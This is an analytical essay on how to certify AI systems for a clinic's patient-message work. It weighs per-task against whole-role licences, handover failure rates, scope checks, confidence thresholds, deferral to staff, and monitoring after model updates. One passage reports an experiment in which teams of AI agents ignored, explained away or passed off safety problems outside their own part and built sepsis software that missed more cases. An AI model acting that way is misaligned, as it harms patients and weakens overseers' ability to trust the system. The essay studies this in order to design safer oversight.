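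In Gans's model of tasks along a line, a benchmark that counted every gap equally could only make the system look better than it is, by a factor of two in the basic version. At the clinic, such a benchmark would make the system look worse than it is, because the most common requests are among those the system handles best. A buyer therefore can't correct a benchmark average with a standard multiplier and needs the separate results.

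Gans recommends that developers report performance by task category, so that each organisation can reweight the results to match its own work. An organisation that knows its task mix can also see which improvements are worth paying for. Halving failures on kidney dosing would lower the overall failure rate by 0.2 percentage points at the clinic and by 2.5 at the kidney centre.

Reweighting assumes that the failure rate for a task type stays the same when the patients change. The kidney centre probably has sicker patients with more complicated doses, so it should still test the system on its own messages.

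### The case for separate certificates

Separate results could still lead to a single verdict. The first argument for separate verdicts is that a single one can hide which patients bear the failures. Suppose the clinic's staff answer every message today and fail seriously on 1% of each type. If the clinic gave the whole role to the system, serious failures would fall from 1,000 to 760 in 100,000 messages, but failures on kidney dosing would rise from 20 to 400. A manager who saw only the average wouldn't know that the clinic had improved the service for everyone else while making it worse for patients with kidney disease.

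Separate certificates also let the clinic use the system where it's good without waiting for the developer to fix the rest. With a 1% limit on each task type, the clinic can license renewals, appointments and laboratory results, which make up 90% of its traffic. The system's failure rate on those three is 0.22%. If staff fail on 1% of the remaining messages, the total falls from 0.76% to 0.30%:

0.90 × 0.22% + 0.10 × 1% = 0.30%

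Here both groups of patients gain. The clinic also keeps most of the labour saving, since staff answer only one message in ten.

Finally, each permission matches the evidence for it. A developer can't use 50,000 good renewals to justify letting its system adjust doses for kidney disease. It needs results on kidney dosing, and if it provides them, the clinic can add that task to the licence without reconsidering the others.

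### Tasks that are hard to separate

All of these advantages depend on a task being easy to separate from the rest of the role. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) argues that how easily tasks can be separated also determines how AI changes jobs. In its model, a job has two tasks, and AI can do one of them. If the tasks are easy to separate (a weak bundle), AI takes over its task and the human job becomes narrower. If they are hard to separate (a strong bundle), AI improves the work but the person keeps the whole job.

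*The task is not the job*, Garicano's essay in Silicon Continent, gives travel booking as an example of a weak bundle of tasks. Once customers could search for flights and buy tickets online, they no longer needed an agent for those tasks, and employment in the trade has fallen by more than 60% since its peak. Accountancy is a stronger bundle because the person who interprets the tax rules for a client also signs the audit and carries the legal risk.

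Unpredictable demand makes a bundle stronger. A routine customer service call can become much more difficult halfway through. Wu spent time with a customer service firm in Hangzhou that had used a specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there told him that separating the routine work from the delicate work would mean constant switching between AI and people, and that coordinating it would cost too much. This is one manager's opinion about one firm, but the manager has experience of the alternative.

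The clinic would have the same problem. A patient might ask to move her appointment because her new tablets make her too dizzy to drive. If the clinic's licence covers appointments but not side effects, a nurse has to take over all or part of the message. If one renewal in ten also raised a question about drug interactions or kidney doses, the clinic would have to hand over 15,000 messages in 100,000 instead of 10,000, making a partial licence less appealing.

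Doing one task can also make a worker better at another. Garicano's example is a radiologist who reads a scan better after talking to the patient and reviewing the clinical record. If somebody else takes over the case, they may not have that knowledge. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, includes this problem in a model of the labour market, in which every worker who receives part of a job has to reconstruct what happened before. Standardised interfaces make it easier to split a job, while AI that only preserves context can lead firms to recombine jobs without automating anything. How strongly tasks belong together therefore depends partly on the software. If a nurse at the clinic gets the patient's message, record and previous replies on one screen, taking kidney dosing out of the role will create much less extra work than if she has to look for them.

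Separating tasks also changes the work that remains. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study production in which the quality of each task affects the value of the others. They find that automating one task changes the return on automating the rest, so a firm may have to automate several together to gain anything. This favours certificates that cover several tasks. But people freed from the automated tasks can spend more time on the bottlenecks, which favours a partial licence. If having fewer routine messages let the clinic's nurses halve their failure rate on the difficult ones to 0.5%, the clinic's total would fall from 0.30% to 0.25%.

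These models describe how firms divide labour, and none of them measures patient harm. But they give a certifier a reason to ask what it costs to separate a task from the rest of the role before writing a licence that depends on that separation.

### Chains with one check at the end

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a series of steps. A person can do a step by hand, or AI can do it and a person checks the output. If AI does several steps in a row, the person checks only the last output, and if it's wrong, the AI starts the chain again. A longer chain fails more often but needs fewer kinds of check.

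In one of their examples, a job has three steps:

| Step | Time to do it by hand | Time to check the AI's output | AI success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If a manager decides about each step separately, the cheapest plan is to do the first two by hand and give the third to AI. This takes 25 + 6 + 4/0.9 = 35.4 units of time. But if AI does all three, the only check takes 4 units, and the average total is:

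4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6

The firm cuts the time the work takes by more than half by giving the AI a step that it fails on 70% of attempts, even though the AI needs about four attempts on average. A manager who approved tasks one by one would not have chosen this plan.

Before applying this reasoning, a clinic should consider that the model assumes the person checking the final output catches every failure, so a failed attempt only wastes time. If the checker mistakenly accepted 5% of the bad outputs, about 13% of all accepted outputs would be bad, compared with 0.6% if AI did only the third step. Where an undetected error can hurt someone, a minimum standard for each step protects against the kind of plan that looks most efficient here.

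The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't. If the suitable and unsuitable steps alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the job takes 28 units of time. If the suitable steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2. By the same logic, a licence for steps two to four of a procedure could save a deployer a lot of work, while a licence for steps two, four and six may save almost none.

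There is some evidence that firms already use AI this way. Demirer and colleagues combined records of which tasks people give to Anthropic's Claude with data on the order of tasks, taken from business processes documented by practitioners and from sequences for whole occupations generated by a language model. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps, those next to steps done by AI were also more likely to be done by AI. This shows how people divide up work but can't show whether the long runs are safe.

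For a chain of steps, it usually makes the most sense to certify the stretch between two human checks. That stretch is longer than a single step but shorter than a role, and the clinic can test it from end to end.

### Responsibility for the whole

Garicano's other reason for keeping tasks together is that it's hard to assign blame for a joint product. If an AI drafts a reply, a nurse signs it and the patient is harmed, both the AI and the nurse contributed to the error. One certificate for the role at least makes it natural for one person or company to answer for the result.

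Dividing the work can also change how carefully anyone looks at the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single AI agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. One member of the team acted as project manager and gave each of the other eight a separate part of the job. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour.

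The teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's software did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, its detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the complete system was safe. When they saw a problem outside their own part, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else.

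The team and the single agent used the same model, so a lack of ability can't explain the difference. A certifier who had tested each part of the job separately could easily have missed it. The experiment has limits as a guide to certification. All five models came from Anthropic, the task forced a conflict between safety and cost, and the gap varied too much between tasks to predict its size elsewhere. For example, Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another.

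The remedies that worked are also compatible with separate certificates. The teams came closest to the single agent when one member was responsible for the safety of the whole system and had authority to change any part of it, and everyone received a written safety specification. Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat didn't reliably help. A clinic that licenses its system task by task could still put one physician in charge of everything that reaches patients, including the messages between the system and the staff.

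### How many handovers can go wrong

The clinic's improvement from 0.76% to 0.30% assumed that no handover fails. But a message can sit in the wrong queue, or a nurse can answer it without seeing an earlier message from the same patient.

In 100,000 messages, the partial licence prevents 460 serious failures and requires 10,000 handovers. If 4.6% of the handovers themselves go seriously wrong, they cause 460 failures and cancel the benefit. This break-even rate is the difference between the system's 5.6% failure rate on the two excluded types combined and the staff's 1%.

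That average combines two very different tasks. For kidney dosing, the break-even is 20% − 1% = 19%, so almost any functioning handover is worth it. For drug interactions, it is 2% − 1% = 1%. The clinic can therefore do better by handing over only the kidney-dosing messages if its handovers are at all unreliable:

| Handovers that go seriously wrong | Serious failures, nothing handed over | Serious failures, kidney dosing and drug interactions handed over | Serious failures, only kidney dosing handed over |
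|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 760 | 300 | 380 |
| 1% | 760 | 400 | 400 |
| 3% | 760 | 600 | 440 |
| 4.6% | 760 | 760 | 472 |
| 10% | 760 | 1,300 | 580 |

Above 1%, the clinic prevents more harm by leaving drug interactions with the system, even though it fails the 1% limit. A fixed limit for each task type doesn't account for this, because it doesn't compare the system with what would otherwise happen to the message.

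Hospitals have studied handovers between people for years without agreeing on how dangerous they are. *Daily handover in surgery* reports that a quarter of handovers are associated with failures in care, and that most problems arise because somebody left out critical information. Many of those failures are minor. But if just under one in five of them were serious by the clinic's definition, handovers that failed this often would cancel the whole benefit of the partial licence.

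The evidence on patient outcomes is mixed. The review *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* found a 44% higher risk of death or complications in hospital when one anaesthetist took over from another during an operation. But 13 of its 14 studies were retrospective, and long, difficult operations are more likely to run past the end of a shift, so the handover may not have caused all the difference.

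In *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026) studied 21,136 emergency visits in Québec that ended in a hospital stay. About half involved at least one handover between emergency physicians. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the risk of death was 11% higher with a handover, with a margin of error from 6% lower to 30% higher. About 8.6% of the patients died, so even a 30% increase would mean fewer than three extra deaths per 100 patients. But the clinic would count many harms short of death, and its messages are much less urgent than these emergency visits. *Patient perspectives on surgical handover quality* says that nobody knows the true rate of harm from poor surgical handovers.

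Handovers from AI to people have even less evidence behind them. *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, a review of one sensitive use of chatbots, found that many sources called for escalation to a person, but none made it a testable step with defined triggers, time limits and a fallback. Having AI write the handover note may not prevent omissions either. In a simulation described in *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, all five AI-drafted notes for patients moving from the operating room to intensive care contained errors, averaging 3.6 per note. Five notes is a tiny sample, though, and a spoken exchange is harder to summarise than a written message.

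A clinic has some advantages over a hospital ward. It can forward the patient's own words and the full record, and a nurse who gets a message has time to read both. The clinic should still count how many handovers go seriously wrong. If it follows 64 randomly chosen handovers to their end and none does, it can be 95% confident that the rate is below 4.6%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, which would justify handing over drug interactions, it needs 299 handovers with none going seriously wrong.

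### One certificate with minimum standards and exclusions

An intermediate form suits many deployers better than a single pass mark or five unrelated licences. The clinic certifies the system for the role, sets a minimum standard that every included task type must meet, and names the tasks the certificate excludes. Hospital committees already do much the same when they grant a gastroenterologist the core privileges but withhold permission to remove very large polyps.

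For the clinic, the certificate might have these terms:

- The system may answer messages from adult outpatients, with an overall serious-failure rate of at most 0.5%.
- No included task type may have a serious-failure rate above 3%.
- The certificate excludes dose adjustments for kidney disease, and those messages go to a pharmacist.
- One named physician answers for all replies, including those to messages that the system hands over.

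The system would meet these terms. It fails on 0.37% of the messages it keeps, and its worst remaining task, drug interactions, has a failure rate of 2%. If 3% of handovers went seriously wrong, the clinic as a whole would have 440 serious failures in 100,000 messages, compared with 600 under the stricter licence and 760 with no exclusions.

The minimum standard for each task prevents good results on renewals from offsetting disastrous results on another task, and the overall limit prevents mediocre results on several tasks from adding up to an unacceptable total. Because the certificate covers the whole role, the clinic also has a reason to test messages that belong to more than one task type, such as the appointment request from the patient who is too dizzy to drive, which five separate tests could all omit.

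Choosing the minimum is the hard part. One defensible approach is to compare the system's failure rate on each task type with the combined failure rate of handing the task over and having staff do it. If staff fail 1% of the time and handovers 3%, the system would keep every task on which it fails less than 4% of the time. But under this rule, the worse a clinic's handovers are, the more errors the system is allowed. A certifier should therefore also set an absolute ceiling on the system's failure rate, and ask the clinic to fix its handovers before using their failures to justify the system's.

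*A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* describes a planned test of a ChatGPT-based chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy, with a similar structure for responding to errors. Any advice that could directly cause physical harm suspends the affected module immediately, while the rest can keep running. Errors that could spoil the preparation lead to an investigation and corrections if they appear in 1% or more of the audited conversations over two weeks. For trivial errors such as ambiguous wording, the threshold is 5% in two consecutive reviews. The protocol shows that a single system can have one overseer and still lose permission for one part of its work, though it doesn't show that these limits are the right ones.

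### When each unit is better

Excluding a task type reduces serious failures when the system's failure rate on it is higher than the staff's rate and the handover's rate combined. In symbols, the saving is:

wᵢ × (pᵢ − s − h)

Here s is the share of these cases on which staff fail seriously, and h is the share of handovers that go seriously wrong. Supporters of whole-role certificates and supporters of per-task certificates disagree mostly because they tend to have different values of h in mind.

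Separate certificates are better when failure rates differ widely between tasks, staff are good at the excluded work, most cases involve only one task, and somebody can recognise the type of case before the system attempts it. Work that arrives as short, self-contained requests often meets these conditions. A deployer that wants AI for only one or two tasks has little reason to certify it for a whole role.

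A single certificate is better when the system performs about equally well on every part of the work, or when each case has many linked steps and information would be lost in a handover between them. For an insurance claim that takes three weeks of letters, estimates and phone calls, for example, the certifier has to test complete claims, because the product rule only roughly predicts how the steps will work together. A single certificate also requires fewer test cases, but this is a weaker reason to choose one, because the clinic saves those cases by not examining the tasks where the danger is.

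In some work, nobody can separate the cases the system handles dangerously badly from the rest. If the clinic couldn't tell which renewals involved patients with failing kidneys, neither kind of certificate would make it safe to let the system reply on its own. The clinic would have to keep a person working on every renewal and use the system as an assistant, which is what Garicano and colleagues expect in a strong bundle.

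The right unit to certify can also change as systems improve. After a tenfold improvement on every task, handing over kidney dosing would prevent harm only if fewer than 1% of handovers went seriously wrong. A clinic that had started with separate licences might then have good reason to merge them.

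## Keeping the system to its certified tasks

A partial licence protects patients only if the excluded messages reach a person. Suppose the clinic licenses its system for renewals, appointments and laboratory results, but not for drug interactions or kidney dosing. If every message goes to the right place, the system makes 200 serious failures per 100,000 messages the clinic receives, or 0.20%. If half of the excluded messages reach the system anyway, it answers 4,000 questions about drug interactions and 1,000 about kidney dosing, which add 80 and 200 serious failures and raise its total to 480, or 0.48%. Including the staff's own failures, the clinic's rate rises from 0.30% to 0.53%, and it loses half the benefit of the partial licence.

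More generally, if a share m of the withheld messages reaches the system anyway, the system commits 200 + 560m serious failures. To keep that figure below 250, the clinic must keep m below about 9%. It should measure m separately for each task type, because a kidney-dosing message that gets through is ten times as likely to end in a serious failure as a question about drug interactions. If the check catches all of 59 randomly chosen kidney-dosing messages, the clinic can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of them.

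### One message, step by step

A patient asks for more metformin, a diabetes drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. The software first classifies the message. The wording suggests a renewal, but her latest blood test shows poor kidney function, so the message belongs under kidney dosing. The software then checks whether its licence covers the task type, the patient and the conditions. The licence does not cover kidney dosing, so the software sends a pharmacist the message, the record and the reason for the handover, and sends the patient a note saying when to expect an answer. If the licence had covered the message, the software would have written the reply itself.

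The case can also change midway. The patient may mention swollen ankles in her second message, or a new blood result may arrive while the system is drafting. The clinic should therefore repeat the classification and the scope check after every new message, and again on the finished draft, because a draft that changes a dose isn't a renewal even if the first message looked like a renewal request.

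Language models may settle on a classification too soon. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes an experiment in which models judged how urgently patients needed care as a conversation unfolded. At each checkpoint, the models could commit to an answer or wait for more of the conversation. Most committed after a quarter or half of it, while three clinicians who judged 50 of the same conversations tended to wait longer. It's probably safer to classify the whole conversation from scratch than to ask a model whether it stands by its first answer.

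### The operational design domain

Engineers who build automated vehicles already define the roads and conditions in which a vehicle may drive itself, which they call its operational design domain. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. A vehicle might drive itself on mapped city streets in dry weather but not in snow. At the edge of its domain, it has to give control back to a driver or, if it has no driver, stop somewhere safe. A regulator can also narrow the domain, as California did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

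Other industries have begun to borrow the idea. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a German specification for railways and a factory inspection example in which a model checks images for defective welds. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a version for AI in general that would also specify the application and the users.

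The most useful habit to copy is stating conditions that somebody can check at the moment of use, though even for vehicles this work is unfinished. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) points out that existing standards typically describe the domain in ordinary prose, which is hard to use in automated tests. "Routine renewals for stable patients" would have the same problem at the clinic. A program can check a narrower rule, such as "same drug and dose as the last prescription, with a kidney result from the past 12 months above the cut-off".

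Telling whether a system is certified for a task is harder in clinical and office work than in driving. A car's map shows whether it is on a freeway, but whether a message is a prescription renewal or a dosing question depends on what the patient means, and sometimes on facts she hasn't mentioned. The fallback is easier, though, because most messages can wait an hour for a nurse, while a car may have seconds to stop safely. Messages about overdoses or chest pain can't wait, so they need to trigger an alarm instead of joining the queue.

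### Fixed lists and separate classifiers

The simplest scope check is a fixed list, which ordinary software enforces outside the model. The clinic should list the drugs the system may renew and send requests for any other drug to a person. A list of forbidden drugs would let through any drug that nobody had thought to forbid.

A hard stop blocks an action regardless of the model's output. For example, the software could refuse to send any renewal if the patient's kidney result is missing, more than a year old or below the cut-off. No message can override this rule, and an engineer can test every branch of it. Utah's prescription pilot also has rules for passing cases to a person. But a hard stop relies on the patient's record, which won't show that a patient with a normal result started taking ibuprofen from the supermarket last week.

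A separate classifier can read the message itself. Artificial Analysis tests "decision models", which choose from a fixed set of options and give a probability for each. In its illustration, a customer complains that payouts have failed for three days, and the model picks a team, decides whether the matter is urgent and rates how upset the customer is. If p is the probability given to the chosen answer, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is:

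50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

A right answer given with 90% confidence scores 99.5 and a wrong one scores 9.5. At 60% confidence, the scores are 92 and 32, so a model loses much more for a wrong answer when it is confident than when it is hesitant. The formula averages, over every possible threshold, the payoff from answering when the model's confidence p is above the threshold and routing the question elsewhere otherwise.

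The same index checks whether a model's decision stays the same when the question is reworded. But the clinic will use only one threshold, and it cares most about the 2% of messages that concern kidney doses, so it has to test the classifier on its own messages. The clinic should also count false alarms, since wrongly handing over 5% of the licensed messages would give staff 4,500 more to answer, on top of 10,000.

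### Setting a confidence threshold

A system can also answer the cases it is confident about and hand over the rest, which researchers call selective answering. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers, and the selective error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 messages and makes 3 serious errors, its coverage is 80% and its selective error rate is 0.375%. Raising the confidence threshold for answering reduces coverage and, if the confidence score tracks accuracy, also reduces the error rate.

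Selective answering could let the clinic license part of a task type that fails as a whole. Suppose the system answers 1,000 drug-interaction messages as a trial, without sending the replies, and clinicians grade them:

| Minimum confidence | Messages answered | Serious failures | 95% upper bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 400 | 0 | 0.75% |
| 95% | 650 | 1 | 0.73% |
| 90% | 800 | 3 | 0.97% |
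| 80% | 900 | 8 | 1.6% |
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2.9% |

If the clinic picked any threshold in the table that passed, each row would be another chance to pass by luck. A method called Learn then Test corrects for this by combining a valid test of each threshold with a correction for the number of tests, as *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. One way to apply it is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first that fails. Here the clinic would stop at 80% and use the 90% threshold. The system could then answer four-fifths of the drug-interaction messages, or 6,400 in every 100,000 messages of all kinds, with 95% confidence that it fails seriously on fewer than 1% of those it answers. The strictest threshold must leave at least 299 answered messages,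 the minimum for a 1% limit.

Some methods provide a weaker guarantee. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) contrasts COIN, which uses upper bounds much as the clinic does, with LEC, which limits the expected number of errors to a fixed fraction of the expected number of answers. LEC is less conservative and can let a system answer more questions. But its guarantee holds on average over many calibrations, so a particular clinic could more easily exceed its limit, and a licence with a fixed limit therefore needs the upper bound.

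The guarantee covers new messages only if they come from the same mix as the graded ones. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes a threshold on held-out data, and states that its results are not guaranteed when the distribution shifts. Suppose the clinic's system makes errors on 4% of the messages it answers from patients on ten or more medicines, and on 0.2% of the others it answers. If those patients send 5% of the answered messages, the overall error rate is 0.39%. If the clinic takes on a nursing home and their share rises to 30%, the rate becomes 1.34%, even though the software is unchanged. The guarantee also lapses when an update changes the confidence scores, because a score of 90% may no longer correspond to the same error rate.

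Even if nothing changes, the limit applies only to the answered messages as a group. A single threshold for all the clinic's traffic would hide errors in kidney dosing, as the overall average did. The clinic therefore needs a separate threshold for each task type, and enough graded cases of that type to set it.

### How well language models know when to decline

A threshold works only if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Most of the evidence shows that models are overconfident. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

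Agents have a similar problem. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), the predicted success rate was 13 percentage points too high for GLM-5.2 and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder set, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found agents that predicted a 77% success rate but achieved 22%. Estimates the agents made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, though the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

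A clinic may still be able to set a useful confidence threshold for an overconfident system. If the system is right only 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, the clinic can learn this from graded cases and raise the threshold. No threshold will help if the system is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A certifier should therefore care more about how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones than about whether they are too high overall.

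Other tests measure whether models decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of factual knowledge, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses wrong when it doesn't know the answer. A June 2026 blog post, arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way*, lists rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. More capable models were not consistently better at declining.

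By November the best result was far lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported a rate of 4.2% for a Google model that was then unreleased. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. The benchmark had changed slightly between the two results, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that scores on the two versions mostly agreed.

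A hallucination rate of 4.2% means that a model answers wrongly on 4.2% of the questions it doesn't get right. A model that gets 45% of the questions right would answer wrongly on 4.2% of the other 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. It would answer 47% of the questions in total (its coverage), and about 4.9% of those answers would be wrong. With the same knowledge and GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86%, a model would answer 92% of the questions and get about half of those wrong. An error rate of 4.9% is much lower, but still well above the clinic's limit. These are also hard questions that models answer from memory, so the clinic can't use these figures to predict the error rate on its own messages.

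Declining more often can reduce false answers, but it also leaves more questions unanswered. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two small models showed the same breadth of knowledge, but the one that declined more often gave false answers 30% of the time, compared with 58.7% for the other. Several models, including GPT-5-Mini, declined about half of the questions.

Training can make a model fairly good at declining the problems it would get wrong. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models on mathematics with different penalties for wrong answers. A version with no penalty, which almost always answered, was right on 88.5% of all the problems but on only 33.6% of those that the model with the mildest penalty declined. With a penalty five times as large, the model declined about twice as many problems, and the version with no penalty would have got 54.8% of those right. Giving up these correct answers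 may still be worthwhile when wrong answers are dangerous.

A model's ability to decline questions is also uneven. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found near-perfect results on one set of unanswerable questions, but on MediQ, a medical set, some models abstained in almost none of the cases where they should have. Training models to reason made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. The models tested are now old, but a clinic still shouldn't treat good refusals on general knowledge questions as evidence that a model will decline when it should on questions about kidney doses.

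The clinic should also apply the threshold in software instead of writing it into the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without an explicit threshold, the model Gemma 27B became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 39%. When given a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

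### Learning when to defer to a person

A confidence threshold ignores how good the person on the other end is. Learned deferral trains two parts together, a classifier that answers and a rejector that decides who should. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out before extending it, the ideal rejector hands a case over when:

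chance that the person is right ≥ chance that the system's best answer is right

If the system is 90% likely to be right about a message and the nurse 85%, the system handles it. If the pharmacist is 97% likely to be right, the message goes to the pharmacist instead.

The person's chance of being right is hard to estimate. The analysis in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes labelled examples with recorded expert answers and a fixed mix of cases, but the clinic has few such examples for rare tasks. A person's accuracy can also change during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% by late morning. The method Mou and colleagues propose tracks a person's recent results and sends that person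 fewer cases when accuracy drops. It beat standard deferral in three sets of tests, but all the experts were simulated.

For a licensed system, this flexibility must apply only within the system's scope. A rejector that detects that a pharmacist is tired might send a kidney-dosing message to the system, which isn't permitted to answer it. The clinic should first check whether each message is in scope, then use learned deferral only to pass some of the in-scope messages to people.

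### The person who takes over

Designers often assume that a person who receives a case from an AI system will handle it as well as if the system had never existed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. Each treated nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. The first three cases came without AI. For the rest, one group saw all the AI's predictions, and the other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. To imitate an imperfect filter, the researchers also withheld a few correct predictions. On the conditions where the predictions were potentially harmful, the results were:

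| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong predictions misled the clinicians, a familiar result of over-reliance. Withholding those predictions prevented the overtreatment but not the undertreatment. Clinicians may have read "defers to you" as a hint that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 among the others, but that comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also contained more physicians. The cases were also vignettes, and clinicians might have been more careful with real patients. Still, a clinic should avoid having its system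 answer half of a message and leave the other half to a nurse, since the answered half may affect how the nurse reads the rest.

The selection of cases can also affect people's judgement. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested three methods for deferring chest X-rays to people. With a target of deferring 10% of the X-rays, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of the rarer class, which made up 3% of the training images. The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, but 62% when nine in ten were. They may have begun to doubt themselves after giving the same answer repeatedly. Sorting galaxies is very different from medical work, and the participants got no feedback. But a pharmacist who gets a long run of doses that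 need lowering could start to second-guess the next one, and Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases they receive may be mostly of one kind.

Participants in both experiments had all the information they needed to judge a case, so the results don't measure the effect of lost context. A nurse who takes over after the patient has answered six questions may get only a summary, and a fact missing from it could matter more than any of these biases. The clinic could have nurses answer a sample of cases, some with the full conversation and others with only the summary, and compare the serious failures. It has reason to be strict, because the break-even rate for handing over drug interactions was only 1%.

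Clinicians may also lose skill when they use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of this in only one study, of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In colonoscopies without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their centres introduced AI detection, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* also cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

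Those endoscopists still saw ordinary patients, whereas the clinic's nurses would see mainly the hard tenth of the messages and could lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. The clinic could send them a random 2% of the messages that pass the scope check, or about 1,800 of every 100,000 messages received. We don't know whether that would be enough practice, but the sample could also reveal messages that the check should have stopped. If 500 withheld messages had slipped past it, about ten would turn up in the sample.

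## Monitoring, updates and withdrawal of a certificate

A test result describes how one configuration performed on one set of messages, judged by one standard. All three can change after the clinic starts using the system, often without anyone at the clinic deciding to change them.

### Why a certificate ages

An update to the model can suddenly change its answers to any kind of message. Developers release new versions several times a year and retire old ones, so the clinic will eventually have to replace the version it tested.

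The task mix usually changes more slowly. If the clinic took on many older patients, kidney dosing could rise above 3.3% of messages, the point at which the system exceeds a 1% failure limit for the whole role. Separate certificates for each task type are more likely to remain valid after such a shift, unless the new patients are also sicker and the failure rate within each task type rises.

Users change their habits too. Patients who learn that replies arrive in seconds may start putting three questions in one message, and a nurse who has approved 500 good drafts may read the next one less carefully. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that people learn where a system tends to go wrong. So an update that makes the system more accurate can still make the person and system perform worse together, if the new errors occur where the person had learned to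 trust it.

Finally, the standard of correct work changes. In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) changed its advice on metformin, a diabetes drug, for patients with weak kidneys. It replaced a cut-off based on the level of creatinine in the blood with one based on an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter. A system that kept following the old rule would have started giving wrong answers even though the system itself had not changed. And if the licence requires the system to do as well as the staff, the system can stop meeting that requirement because the staff improved.

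### Updates that raise the average and break a task

In machine learning, a negative flip is a case that the old version of a system got right and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the clinic runs both versions on 1,000 messages, and serious failures drop from 40 to 30. The new version may have fixed 25 failures and introduced 15 negative flips. If most of those 15 concern laboratory results, the clinic may have to withdraw that task even though the system improved overall.

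In the best-known early example, Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023, while the weaker GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that results like these showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. That distinction is important to anyone studying the model, but it matters less to a clinic, which certifies the model's behaviour.

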